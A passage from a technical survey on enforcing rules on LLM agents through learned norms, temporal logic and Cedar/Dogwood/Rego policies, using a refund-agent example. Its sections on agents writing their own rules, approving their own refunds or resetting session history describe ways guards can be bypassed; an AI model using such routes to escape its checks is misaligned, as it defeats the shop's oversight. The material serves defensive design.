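### What the bridge tests showed

Baum and colleagues ran no experiments. Dargasz built a first implementation and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, including some with random events and one with a larger state space. The agent learned its reasons from corrections and followed the duties it inferred from those reasons. Dargasz also compared it with an agent trained on a weighted sum of moral and practical rewards, and describes the overall results as promising but preliminary.

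The judge in these tests was a program with hand-written rules, so the results show that an agent can recover existing rules, which the designer could have installed directly. Learning from corrections is worthwhile when the judge is a person who can recognise a bad decision but couldn't have listed the rules in advance, and these tests didn't include such a judge.

The agent also starts with no rules, so it has to let somebody drown before it learns that drowning matters. That is harmless in a simulation, but a shop would want to start with its written policy and use corrections only to refine it.

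Dargasz also discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. The rule about drowning has the same force whether a rescue is nearly certain to succeed or nearly hopeless. Similarly, `check` treats a third claim the same as a thirtieth unless someone writes a separate rule for each.

### GRACE and the therapy assistant

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents of almost any design, including language model agents. GRACE has three components. The Moral Module applies the ranked rules to the situation and outputs the permitted types of action. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, proposes a concrete action. The Guard checks the proposal and can block it or ask for another. A Moral Advisor outside the system, such as a supervisor or an expert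 committee, supplies the corrections.

The main example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It must protect private data, and it must follow the patient's explicit wishes, which take priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is private, so the Moral Module permits only actions that protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm. The Moral Module then adds a reporting rule and ranks it above privacy.

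The patient then sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. No ranking determines whether reporting outweighs the patient's wish, so the Moral Module permits either reporting or respecting the wish, and the language model chooses between them.

The clause the patient added therefore permits the assistant to stay silent about a danger it would otherwise have to report. Under Horty's definitions, the reporting rule also defeats the privacy rule as soon as the facts trigger the reporting rule, even if the assistant then decides not to report. So if the assistant respects the patient's wish, no rule protects the patient's location any longer. An advisor could fix this by ranking reporting above wishes, but only after noticing the case.

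The Guard's test is also too loose for some cases. Jahn and colleagues define it so that an action passes if it fits *some* permitted type, which works when the permitted types are alternatives, as they are here. But if two compatible duties apply at once, an action could satisfy one and break the other. Baum and colleagues avoid this by using the intersection.

There is still little evidence that GRACE works in practice. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, `rbama` for reinforcement learning and `guardiance` for language models. They treat these as evidence that the approach is feasible but give no measurements from either. They plan to evaluate how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably agents follow the rules, and how well the system incorporates advice from real people.

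### Linking a type of action to a call

Horty's rules recommend types of action, such as "assess the risk of self-harm", but a harness receives individual calls. Jahn and colleagues define such a type as a logical test on a whole sequence of actions and their effects, so the Guard has to decide whether a proposed call belongs to a sequence that would pass the test.

This is easy when the permitted type is "report the danger" and the assistant proposes to dial a number, because the Guard can check whether the number belongs to an emergency service. "Assess the risk" is much harder to check because no tool has that name. The assistant might do it by asking a careful question, and whether a question assesses risk depends on its meaning. A program would probably need a second language model to judge that, and the second model will make mistakes. Jahn and colleagues accept that the check may be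 "probabilistic at best" in some settings. Baum and colleagues assume that somebody has listed the suitable first steps for every type of action in every state, and leave learning such a list to future work.

In the shop, "have a manager review the claim" is better defined by the result than by the call to `ask_manager`, since the agent could call `ask_manager` to ask about the opening hours. `check` should be satisfied only when the manager's reply marks the claim on this order as reviewed. The program can verify that reliably, but it can't tell whether the manager looked for fraud or just clicked a button.

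### Fixed rules and fixed ranks

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, presents an older design that gives the agent a fixed set of norms, written in advance rather than learned. As Dargasz describes it, the agent first chooses an action, and a theorem prover then checks whether it complies with the duties that follow from the norms.

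The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties that allow exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes its three kinds of rule. Strict rules hold without exception, defeasible rules hold unless there is evidence to the contrary, and *defeaters* block a conclusion without establishing the opposite one. These suit the shop well, since R1 can be strict, R2 defeasible, and the heater exception a defeater. The exception lifts the ban on refunding the heater without a manager but creates no duty to refund it. The default rules that Baum and colleagues use always produce a duty, so they cannot directly express a mere permission.

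The older logic is also faster to compute, taking time proportional to the size of the rule set, whereas Baum and colleagues test every possible scenario. Twenty rules give about a million scenarios (2²⁰), though a program could test fewer by leaving out rules that the facts don't trigger.

Jahn and colleagues object that fixed norms must capture the full moral complexity of a setting from the start, which is hardly realistic for a general-purpose agent. It may be realistic enough for a refund desk with six tools. Another advantage of fixed norms is that a lawyer can read them before the agent handles any money.

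Another option is to fix the ranks but not the rules. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running language model agents over long periods, sorts norms into 14 tiers, with ethics at the top, aesthetics at the bottom, and law, professional duty and safety in between. A norm from a higher tier overrides one from a lower tier, and within a tier, "required" beats "ought". If the shop classed the fraud check as a legal duty and prompt payment as a professional one, the check would win without anyone correcting the agent. The hard part is then the classification. Springdrift places safety below professional duty, for example, and a hospital might well want the reverse.

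*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) questions whether any fixed ordering can be adequate. In its example, an assistant declines unsolicited media requests by default, until one comes from a long-standing collaborator writing as a journalist. The same fact can support an action in one case and count against it in another, and no underlying rule determines which. If this is right, corrections will never be complete. Horty's framework partly answers this with theories where the ranking depends on reasons, so that a broken heater in January could raise `prompt` above `check`. Dargasz describes such theories but builds on simpler ones with a fixed ranking.

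### If the agent supplied the reasons

In all of these designs, someone other than the agent supplies the reasons. Baum and colleagues rely on a judge, and Neufeld and colleagues rely on the designer. Jahn and colleagues would in principle let an agent challenge the rules, but the advisor makes the final decision.

Letting the agent write its own rules would undermine the safety argument for narrowing, because an extra default rule can add options as well as remove them. If the agent adds "the customer is upset → refund at once" and ranks it above `check`, the fraud check is skipped. If the agent leaves the new rule unranked, the conflict produces two proper scenarios and a random choice between them, so the check may still be skipped. Even if the agent writes no rules, a false fact can cause the same problem by triggering a strong rule that the shop wrote.

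Ranking all the agent's rules last can also fail as a remedy. Suppose one shop rule allows only `ask_manager` and `notify`, and another allows only `ask_manager` and `reject`. Together they leave only `ask_manager`. The agent then adds a bottom-ranked rule that allows only `notify` and `reject`. Any two of the three rules are compatible, but no action satisfies all three. In Horty's definition, a rule defeats another only if it contradicts that rule on its own, so neither shop rule defeats the agent's. The agent's rule can therefore form a proper scenario with either shop rule, and the program may pick a scenario that allows `notify` or `reject`, both of which the shop's rules together exclude.

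The shop should therefore keep the agent's rules out of the ranking. The program can first resolve conflicts among the shop's own rules, then use the agent's rules to narrow the set of allowed calls. If that would leave no calls, the program can ignore the agent's rules.

The agent's explanation can still help the person who writes the corrections. "The parcel arrived broken, so I will refund it" translates into `broken parcel → refund`, the same form the judge uses. A manager reviewing the suspicious claim can see that the explanation leaves out the two earlier claims and reply with the missing reason. The correction is the same whether the agent overlooked those claims or noticed them and didn't mention them.

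## Translating a sentence into temporal logic

A ranking decides which rule takes precedence, but the program still needs each rule as a formula. The first step is to choose *predicates*, the yes-or-no tests that a formula can use, and tie each one to a tool call or its result. The next steps are to recognise the sentence's pattern, write the formula and bind its variables. Language models can do much of this, but their accuracy varies widely from test to test.

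### Building R1 from its words

R1 reads "no refund before the customer is verified", and each part of it corresponds to part of the formula.

| Words in R1 | Part of the formula | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" | `refund(o)` | A `refund` call with order number `o` |
| "the customer is verified" | `verified(o)` | A successful result from `verify_customer` for `o` |
| "no … before …" | `¬ … W …` | The order of steps in the trace |

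Together these give `¬refund(o) W verified(o)`.

It helps to fix the list of predicates before translating. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against an operator's rules. Its predicates include `Call(T)`, which is true when the agent calls tool `T`, and `OutHas(T, p)`, which is true when the tool's result matches a pattern `p`. Others compare a number in the call's arguments, or a running count of calls, with a limit. A program can evaluate all of these without using a model.

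The difference between a call and its result is easy to miss. Xiao and colleagues write "refund only after a policy check" as follows, with `r` for the refund tool and `c` for the check:

`(¬Call(r) U Call(c)) ∨ G ¬Call(r)`

`U` ("until") is like `W`, except that the second event must eventually happen. The part after `∨` allows runs with no refund, so the whole formula is equivalent to `¬Call(r) W Call(c)`. Unlike R1, it permits a refund as soon as the agent has called the check, even if the check failed.

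### What happens without the order number

Suppose the agent makes two calls:

1. `verify_customer(order=81)`, which succeeds
2. `refund(order=82, amount=150)`

Without the variable, R1 becomes `¬refund W verified`. The first call satisfies this formula for the rest of the run, so the second call goes through.

Plain LTL has no variables, so the program has to keep a separate copy of the formula for each order number. The first call satisfies the copy for order 81. The copy for order 82 still requires a verification of that order, so the program blocks the second call.

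Xiao and colleagues link two calls in another way. The program can store a value under a name, and a predicate `Match(f, k)` tests whether argument `f` equals the value stored under `k`. If the program stores the order number after each successful verification, R1 becomes `G (Call(refund) → Match(order, verified_order))`. This also blocks the refund of order 82. But if each verification overwrites the last, the rule wrongly stops an agent that verifies 81 and then 82 from refunding 81, though it still blocks refunds of unverified orders.

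R2 needs a second variable, the amount `a`, so that a manager's approval covers only the refund the manager saw. Its predicate becomes `approved(o, a)`.

R3 raises the question of which orders it applies to. An extra copy of R1 does no harm, because it only forbids refunds on an order that nobody has verified. An extra copy of R3 creates work. If an old order appears in the customer's history and the program starts a copy for it, the agent has to refund or reject that order before it can finish. Tying the obligation to a complaint fixes this:

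`G (complaint(o) → F (refunded(o) ∨ rejected(o)))`

### The translators of 2023

Much of the current approach goes back to 2023. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to match fragments of a sentence with fragments of a formula, much like the table for R1. A user can correct one fragment and run the translation again, which is easier than rewriting the whole formula.

Five experts wrote 36 deliberately difficult sentences. Using an early OpenAI model for writing code, nl2spec translated 44.4% of them correctly at the first attempt and 86.1% after up to three rounds of corrections. The researchers made the corrections themselves and knew what each formula should be, so a shop manager who can't recognise a wrong formula would gain less from the correction rounds.

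Some errors came from ambiguous English. One expert wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", meaning that `b` holds immediately or one step later. The intended formula was `G (a → (b ∨ X b))`, where `X` means "at the next step". The model produced `G (a → X X b)`, which requires `b` to hold exactly two steps later. At least nine of the 36 sentences were ambiguous, and only their writers could settle what they meant.

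Other systems separate the names in a sentence from its structure. "No refund before verification" and "no painting before sanding" share the structure `¬a W b`, so a model that has learned to translate one should be able to translate the other. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) collected 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas and trained models on versions with the specific predicates hidden. Lang2LTL, from the same year, finds the phrases that name things, matches each to a predicate, and then translates the sentence with placeholders in place of those phrases. ContrAgent also translates with placeholders, then fills them from its fixed list and turns the formula back into English for a person to review. The placeholders `a` and `b` don't show that the refund and the verification concern the same order, so the step that fills them has to restore that link.

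*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang et al., 2025) later compared these methods on 182 instructions for robots. Lang2LTL scored 82.9% with examples the researchers wrote for such tasks, but only 53.5% with its original ones. nl2spec scored 73.2% without user corrections. Examples suited to the domain thus mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

### Accuracy with newer models

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents. At the first attempt, GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The sample is small, and newer models may well do better. But even GPT-5.2 got about one formula in six wrong, which is too many for rules that a program will enforce automatically.

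The models did worst on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. Across all six, only 17% of attempts were correct. A shop might similarly write "refunds are allowed except during a fraud review". The typical mistake gives:

`G (¬review(o) → refund_allowed(o))`

During a review, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true whatever the agent does, and the rule blocks nothing in the one situation it was meant to cover. The correct formula is `G (review(o) → ¬refund(o))`. The wrong version follows the English more closely, so a reviewer could easily approve it.

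*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. The team generated 1,475 formulas, turned them into English with fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. A program then checked whether each model's translation was logically equivalent to the original formula. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested. Some had nine levels of temporal operators, far more than any rule in the shop, so these figures are probably too pessimistic for R1 to R3.

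In another respect the test was too easy, because its predicates had names like `prop_1` and the models only had to work out the logic. When Bayat and colleagues used instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, which also required matching phrases to predicates, Opus 4.7 fell to 48.4%. A translator for the shop must do the same matching to work out which predicate "the customer is verified" refers to.

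A grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that, on sentences the translator had to interpret in context, 93.7% of the system's formulas were grammatical and 86.2% also passed automatic checks that they could be satisfied and were not trivial, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Restricting a model to valid syntax is still worthwhile, especially for a small model that a shop runs on its own computers. In the *LTLGuard* (2026) experiments, combining syntax restrictions with similar examples also gave some of the largest gains in semantic accuracy.

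### A statistical limit on errors

ConformalNL2LTL offers a guarantee about how often its translations are correct. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for choosing a set of answers that contains the right one with a given probability. The program builds the formula one symbol at a time:

1. It asks a model (GPT-4o in the tests) for the next symbol ten times and counts how often each answer appears.
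2. It keeps every answer whose share of the valid replies reaches a threshold.
3. If several answers remain, it asks a second model in the same way and keeps the answers that pass for both.
4. If there are still several, the user chooses. If the right answer is missing, the user can stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

The threshold comes from 200 tasks with known formulas. For each task, the program finds the lowest share that either model gave to a correct symbol and subtracts it from 1 to get a score. For a target of 95%, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 191st, because 201 × 0.95 rounds up to 191. If that score is 0.4, the program keeps answers with a share of at least 0.6.

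Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that `P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α`, where `φ` is the formula, `ξ` is the task and `α` is the accepted error rate. The proof assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the 200 calibration tasks, and that the user picks the right answer whenever it is offered. The probability is an average over tasks, so the translation of a particular sentence may be much more likely to be wrong.

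On similar tasks, targets of 95%, 97% and 99% gave success rates of 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. Even at the 99% target, the user had to help with only 4% of formulas. On different kinds of tasks, such as communication and answering questions, the success rates fell to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5%.

An agent's stated reasons fit the first assumption poorly because their wording may change whenever the shop updates the model. An attacker who can influence the reasons will also look for sentences unlike those in the calibration set.

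### Filling in a form instead

A model can also fill in a form and leave the logic to ordinary code. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a language model records of an agent's failed and successful runs and ask it for rules that would prevent the failures. Unusually, the rules come from the agent's side, although the model derives them from past runs rather than from reasons the agent gave before acting.

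For each rule, the model picks one of six operators, fills in its parameters from a fixed menu and writes a message that the agent sees when the rule applies. A fixed compiler then produces the guard.

| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ordered_once` | Blocks one type of action until another has happened |
| `no_op_repeat` | Blocks an immediate repeat of an action that changed nothing |
| `idempotence_block` | Blocks an action whose effect has already occurred |
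| `revisit_block` | Blocks a return to a place visited since a given action |
| `relevance_filter` | Limits a type of action to candidates named in the task |
| `generic_deref` | Links a vague term, such as "the substance", to the thing the task means |

Before using a guard, the program replays it on the recorded runs. The guard has to block something in at least 30% of the failed runs. It may block at most 15% of the actions that had an effect in the reference runs, and at most 10% of the actions in successful runs.

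In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school experiments, the agent has to select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the run. The guards cut the share of runs with a violation from 70% to 0% and raised the average score by 10.1 points. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the share fell from 40% to 1% and the score rose by 8.0 points. When the same rules were only written into the prompt, the share was 70% in ScienceWorld and 39% in WebShop.

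The fall in violations is partly automatic, because Zhao and colleagues used the same guards to block violations and to count them. The higher scores are better evidence that the rules were useful. In a separate ScienceWorld comparison, averaged over three repetitions, the full system still had a violation rate of 16.7%.

The system also produced accepted rules for only 10 of the 30 types of ScienceWorld task. In 71% of rejections, the proposed rule blocked nothing in the failed runs. The researchers had added `revisit_block` to an earlier menu of five operators because many rejected proposals seemed to need it, but this didn't increase the number of task types with an accepted rule. This is a smaller version of the translation problem, because the model could describe a failure in words without producing a rule that caught it.

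The refund agent would need a different menu. `ordered_once` resembles R1, but it lifts its ban once and for all, so one verification could unlock every order. No operator covers R2's threshold or R3's obligation. A form for R1 might look like this:

```
{"pattern": "before", "first": "verify_customer.success",
 "then": "refund", "same": ["order"]}
```

The compiler can reject any `before` rule with an empty `same` field, so the model can't omit the order number. If the menu contains only bans and obligations, the model can't translate the sentence about fraud reviews into a permission, which would block nothing.

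The `limits` field attached to the refund call already works as such a form for the agent's own reasons. The entry `"orders": [81]` compiles directly to `G (refund(o) → o = 81)`. The agent may still enter the wrong number, but under narrowing that mistake can only block refunds. Free translation is still useful for the shop's manual, which may contain rules that no menu covers, and a person has time to review each formula there.

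### People misread formulas too

Human review depends on the reviewer understanding the formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) tested how well people understand LTL formulas, in four rounds with students from a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a formula was true of a given trace. They made errors in all three tasks, most often when writing formulas from English, and the researchers made similar errors to the students.

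One question was whether the formula `Red` is true of a trace in which a red light is off at the first step and on afterwards. It isn't, because a formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first step. If somebody leaves the `G` out of R2, the program checks only the agent's first call for a missing approval.

Confusing `U` with `W` is another easy mistake. `¬refund(o) U verified(o)` looks like R1, but it also requires a successful verification at some point. An agent that rejects a complaint because the customer failed verification would then break the rule.

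ContrAgent translates the formula back into English, which saves the reviewer from reading symbols. But "there is no refund until the customer is verified" fits both versions of the formula, so the reviewer could approve the wrong one.

### Words that no tool can check

Some sentences resist translation even though their logic is simple. "Ask for a photo before a refund unless it would upset the customer" could become:

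`G (refund(o) → photo(o) ∨ would_upset(o))`

The formula is fine, but `would_upset(o)` refers to a reaction that hasn't happened yet, so no tool can report it and a second model could only predict it.

"Reasonable" is easier, because the shop can replace "within a reasonable time" with 30 days and accept that the limit will sometimes be unfair. For "urgent", it can list the facts that count, such as a broken heater in January. Both replacements change the meaning of the rule, so the shop, not the translator, should make them. Xiao and colleagues were stricter with one set of customer-service policies. They kept the 37 rules that a program could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that needed facts from the company's database.

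If the shop keeps such a predicate, it also has to decide what the program does when the predicate's value is unknown. Treating `would_upset(o)` as false is safe, because the agent then has to ask for the photo. But under the rule "no refund if the claim looks suspicious", treating the unknown predicate as false would let the refund through. The default therefore has to depend on whether the predicate lifts a ban or imposes one.

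## Writing and enforcing rules as policy code

The refund agent's rules could run as *access policies*, sets of rules that permit or forbid requests. Companies have long used them to control what employees and programs can do. *Policy-as-code* means writing these policies in a language a machine can evaluate, such as Cedar or Rego. A program called a policy engine checks each request against the policies and returns "allow" or "deny". A basic access policy can express less than LTL because it applies to one request at a time, but it is quick to evaluate and easier to analyse.

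### How a policy engine decides

Cedar is an open-source language developed by AWS. As Manning's *The building blocks of policy* explains, a Cedar request has four parts: principal, action, resource and context. For a refund, the principal is whoever makes the request, and the action is the `refund` tool. The resource is the thing acted on, which in AWS's service is the gateway. The context holds the call's arguments and any other facts the surrounding software supplies.

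The engine compares the request with every policy, in any order. If a `forbid` policy applies, the engine denies the request. If none applies and at least one `permit` policy does, it allows the request. If no policy applies, it denies the request.

R2, which requires a manager's approval from 200 euros, might look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Shop::Action::"refund", resource);

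forbid (principal, action == Shop::Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount >= 200 }
unless { context has approved && context.approved };
```

| Request | `permit` applies | `forbid` applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 euros, no approval | Yes | No | Allow |
| 350 euros, no approval | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| 350 euros, approved | Yes | No | Allow |

R1 needs a similar `forbid` for unverified customers, since this `permit` covers every refund.

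In the R2 policy, `context.input.amount` is the number the agent wrote in its call, but `context.approved` has to come from the shop's own software, after it has looked up the manager's reply for this refund. If the approval were one of the call's arguments, the agent could approve its own refund by writing `true`. AWS makes the same distinction in an example about bulk discounts, where the customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter and the order quantity comes from the model.

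The `has` test is needed because Cedar skips any policy that causes an error during evaluation. Without the test, a missing `approved` field would disable the `forbid`, and the 350-euro refund would go through.

A rule can also use the wrong unit. If the `refund` tool takes amounts in cents, `amount >= 200`, meant as 200 euros, sends the agent to a manager for any refund of two euros or more.

In Cedar, `forbid` always overrides `permit`. If the shop added a separate `permit` for heaters in January, R2 would still forbid the refund. The shop would have to add the exception to R2 itself, as a second `unless` clause.

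This fixed order suits narrowing well, because a `forbid` policy can't add permissions. One standing policy is enough to enforce the agent's stated limits on orders:

```
forbid (principal, action == Shop::Action::"refund", resource)
when { context has stated_orders &&
       !context.stated_orders.contains(context.input.order) };
```

Here `stated_orders` is the harness's list of the orders the agent has limited itself to. If the agent has stated no limit, the policy doesn't apply and only the shop's rules do.

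### From English to Cedar

AWS released a preview of its gateway service, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available in March 2026. An administrator can write the rules directly in Cedar or describe them in English.

AWS describes the translation as a loop:

1. A language model turns the English into Cedar policies.
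2. A program generates a schema from the tool descriptions, listing the tools and their arguments, and checks the policies against it. This catches a policy about a tool called `refunds` when the tool's name is `refund`.
3. Cedar Analysis converts each policy into a mathematical formula and looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.
4. The errors guide corrections to the policies.

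One of AWS's examples permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". Nobody has two tiers, so the policy permits nothing. The author meant "or". Another example allows a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which covers every order.

When the administrator attaches the policies to a gateway, a further analysis checks how they interact. For example, one policy might permit refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each makes sense on its own, but the second blocks every refund that the first permits. The analysis reports the conflict, and the gateway rejects the set.

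The same tools can compare two versions of a policy set across all possible requests. In AWS's example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and an administrator changes the exclusion to apply only to orders above 200 units. This loosens the policy, even though the added condition looks stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The comparison labels the new version "more permissive". *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this kind of comparison as one reason NVIDIA's agent sandbox is adopting Cedar.

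None of these checks would detect the error if the model translated R2 as `amount > 200`, because that policy is valid, possible to satisfy and free of conflicts.

### Limits that depend on earlier calls

Cedar is *stateless*, so it gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before. It can't count refunds or store a verification, so the shop's software has to keep the record of approvals for the R2 policy above.

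In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences of actions (*Introducing Dogwood: runtime verification for AI agents*). Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Dogwood adds conditions marked `temporal`, which depend on the history of tool calls and results. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the interpreter turns each temporal condition into a context field, which it fills from the history before Cedar decides. This automates what the shop did by hand with `context.approved`.

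AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a bank's rule that refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval. Adapted to the shop, it becomes:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount >= 200 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"ask_manager"::response{
    input.order:     context.input.order,
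    input.amount:    context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The condition checks for an approved call to `ask_manager` in the past 24 hours for the same order and amount. The bank's version matches only the charge number, so an approval covers a refund of any size on that charge.

Even the stricter version would let the agent pay the same 350 euros several times within the 24 hours, because the approval stays valid after it is used. The shop needs a second rule that allows one refund per order. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, points out that if a program also caps each refund at the purchase price, the shop can work out exactly how much it could lose, whatever prompt injection the agent encounters.

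Dogwood can count events and add up amounts over a period, which would catch a large refund split into several small ones. Whoever writes such a rule must choose whether to add up requests or results. InfoQ relays AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 cap on transfers that sends three transfers of $2,000 before any has finished. A policy that adds up results computes a total of zero and allows all three, while a policy that adds up requests blocks the third. But adding up requests also counts failed attempts, so a few errors at the payment service could block a legitimate refund. Rules that require approval must count results, because a request for approval may not have been granted.

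The history covers only one session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller chooses the session's ID, so a caller can clear the history by starting a new session. This is harmless for R1, because the agent only has to verify the customer again. But it would also reset the count for a limit of one refund per order, allowing a second refund. The shop should therefore generate the ID outside the agent and keep a permanent record of paid refunds in its order system.

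According to the documentation, adding or changing a temporal policy ends the sessions in progress, and each new session starts with an empty history. If the shop added a temporal policy every time the agent stated a limit, it would keep erasing the record of the customer's verification and the manager's approval. A standing policy that reads the agent's limits as data, like the one with `stated_orders`, avoids this.

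Cedar's analysis tools don't work on Dogwood's temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Dogwood doesn't yet handle obligations like R3, but rules about what must eventually happen are on its roadmap, according to InfoQ.

### A medical policy that blocked almost every write

A policy can pass every automated check and still block far too much. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, compiled a hospital policy into Cedar and ran it on records of agents in MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read and update electronic patient files.

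The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so Hong and colleagues wrote one in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (2026). The policy has 88 rules, drafted by GPT-5.2 and extended through a hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues then coded 23 of the rules by hand. Giving the agent typed tools instead of raw web requests cut the share of unsafe runs from 39% to 23% on ordinary tasks and from 78% to 62% on adversarial ones. Enforcing the hand-coded rules brought both figures to zero, but this result was guaranteed because they counted only violations of those 23 rules.

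Mondl and colleagues gave the whole policy to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the Cedar code. Cedar's own tools checked the syntax and the schema, and looked for conflicts and for *vacuous rules*, which constrain nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code matched the text. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further restrictions from Hong and colleagues' server code, because the policy text didn't contain them. They then replayed the recorded runs and counted those in which Cedar denied at least one call. These are the results for runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's file:

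| Agent's setup | Ordinary runs blocked | Adversarial runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Typed tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Typed tools and the 23 hand-coded rules | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues read these figures as a sign of broad coverage, and the compiled rules did block 85 runs that the 23 hand-coded rules had not flagged. But a useful policy must also let permitted actions through. Across the three setups, this policy blocked 253 of 259 ordinary runs with a write (98%) and all 99 adversarial ones, while a single rule forbidding every write would have blocked 100% of both.

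Some of the blocked runs probably broke the hospital's policy, but the study can't show how many because nobody sorted the writes into those the 88 rules permit and those they forbid.

The two rules with the most denials, 416 each, suggest a cause. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before writing, and the other requires confirmation of every write. If the recorded tasks included nobody who could give that confirmation, no agent could have complied, and the policy would block all writes, even sensible ones.

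With typed tools, Cedar blocked 173 of the 300 ordinary runs, including 79 that contained a write and 94 of the 216 that only looked things up. These totals come from Mondl and colleagues, and they contradict the paper's statement that runs without a write can't be blocked. One rule about keeping queries narrow fired 139 times over the whole experiment.

The replay may also make the policy look more disruptive than it would be in use, because a live agent could respond to a denial by asking for the confirmation and trying again, whereas a recorded agent can't react. The study deliberately measured enforcement and not usefulness, so it didn't measure how many patients' records an agent could still update. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way too often.

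A shop can look for this problem before enforcing any rules. AWS's gateway has a log-only mode that records what a temporal policy would have decided without blocking the call. If R2 would stop 98% of ordinary refunds, the shop would see this in the log within a day and could check whether the tool's amounts are in cents.

### Testing permissions as well as bans

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, come closer to measuring discrimination, because they test each compiled policy in both directions. Their system translates English into Rego, the language of the widely used engine Open Policy Agent. R2 might look like this in Rego:

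```
default allow := false
allow if { input.tool == "refund"; input.amount < 200 }
allow if { input.tool == "refund"; input.approved == true }
```

Rego has no built-in `forbid` that overrides everything else, so the policy author must write the default denial and any precedence between rules. In this version, a missing approval is safe because the third line fails and the default denial applies.

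Prose2Policy first extracts the parts of a rule, such as who may do what to which resource and under what conditions. It then generates policy code, compiles it, and tests it with requests the policy should allow (positive tests) and requests it should deny (negative tests). The system accepted 389 of 485 statements from an existing collection as clear access rules, and the code for 371 of those compiled. Of the compiled policies, 82.2% passed their positive tests and 98.9% passed their negative tests.

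The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a Rego file containing only `default allow := false` would pass every negative test. Only the positive tests expose overblocking, and about one policy in six failed them.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy mostly blame the automatically written tests. They have some evidence for this, since the positive pass rate drops to 62.1% when fixed rules write the tests instead of a language model. But the system derives both the policy and its tests from the same extracted parts. If it misreads "200 euros or more" as "more than 200 euros", both will contain the mistake and the test will still pass. To avoid this, the researchers plan to generate the two separately. They also ran no agents, so the figures measure the code and are only weak evidence of how much work an agent could finish under it.

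### Who writes the rules, and when

The systems differ in who writes the rules and in how much the author knows about the task at that point.

| System | Who writes the rules | When |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A person | Before the agent runs |
| Hong and colleagues | The researchers, from a written policy | Before the agent runs |
| AgentCore Policy, Mondl and colleagues, Prose2Policy | A language model, from a person's text or a written policy | Before the agent runs |
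| Conseca | A language model | Once for each task |
| Progent | A language model | During the run |

AgentSpec, the system in *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025), provides a small language for handwritten rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For R2, the event would be a refund, the condition would be an amount of 200 euros or more, and the response would be to ask a person to confirm. AgentSpec also allows a response in which a language model reflects on the action before continuing, but this isn't a hard constraint because the model may still take the action.

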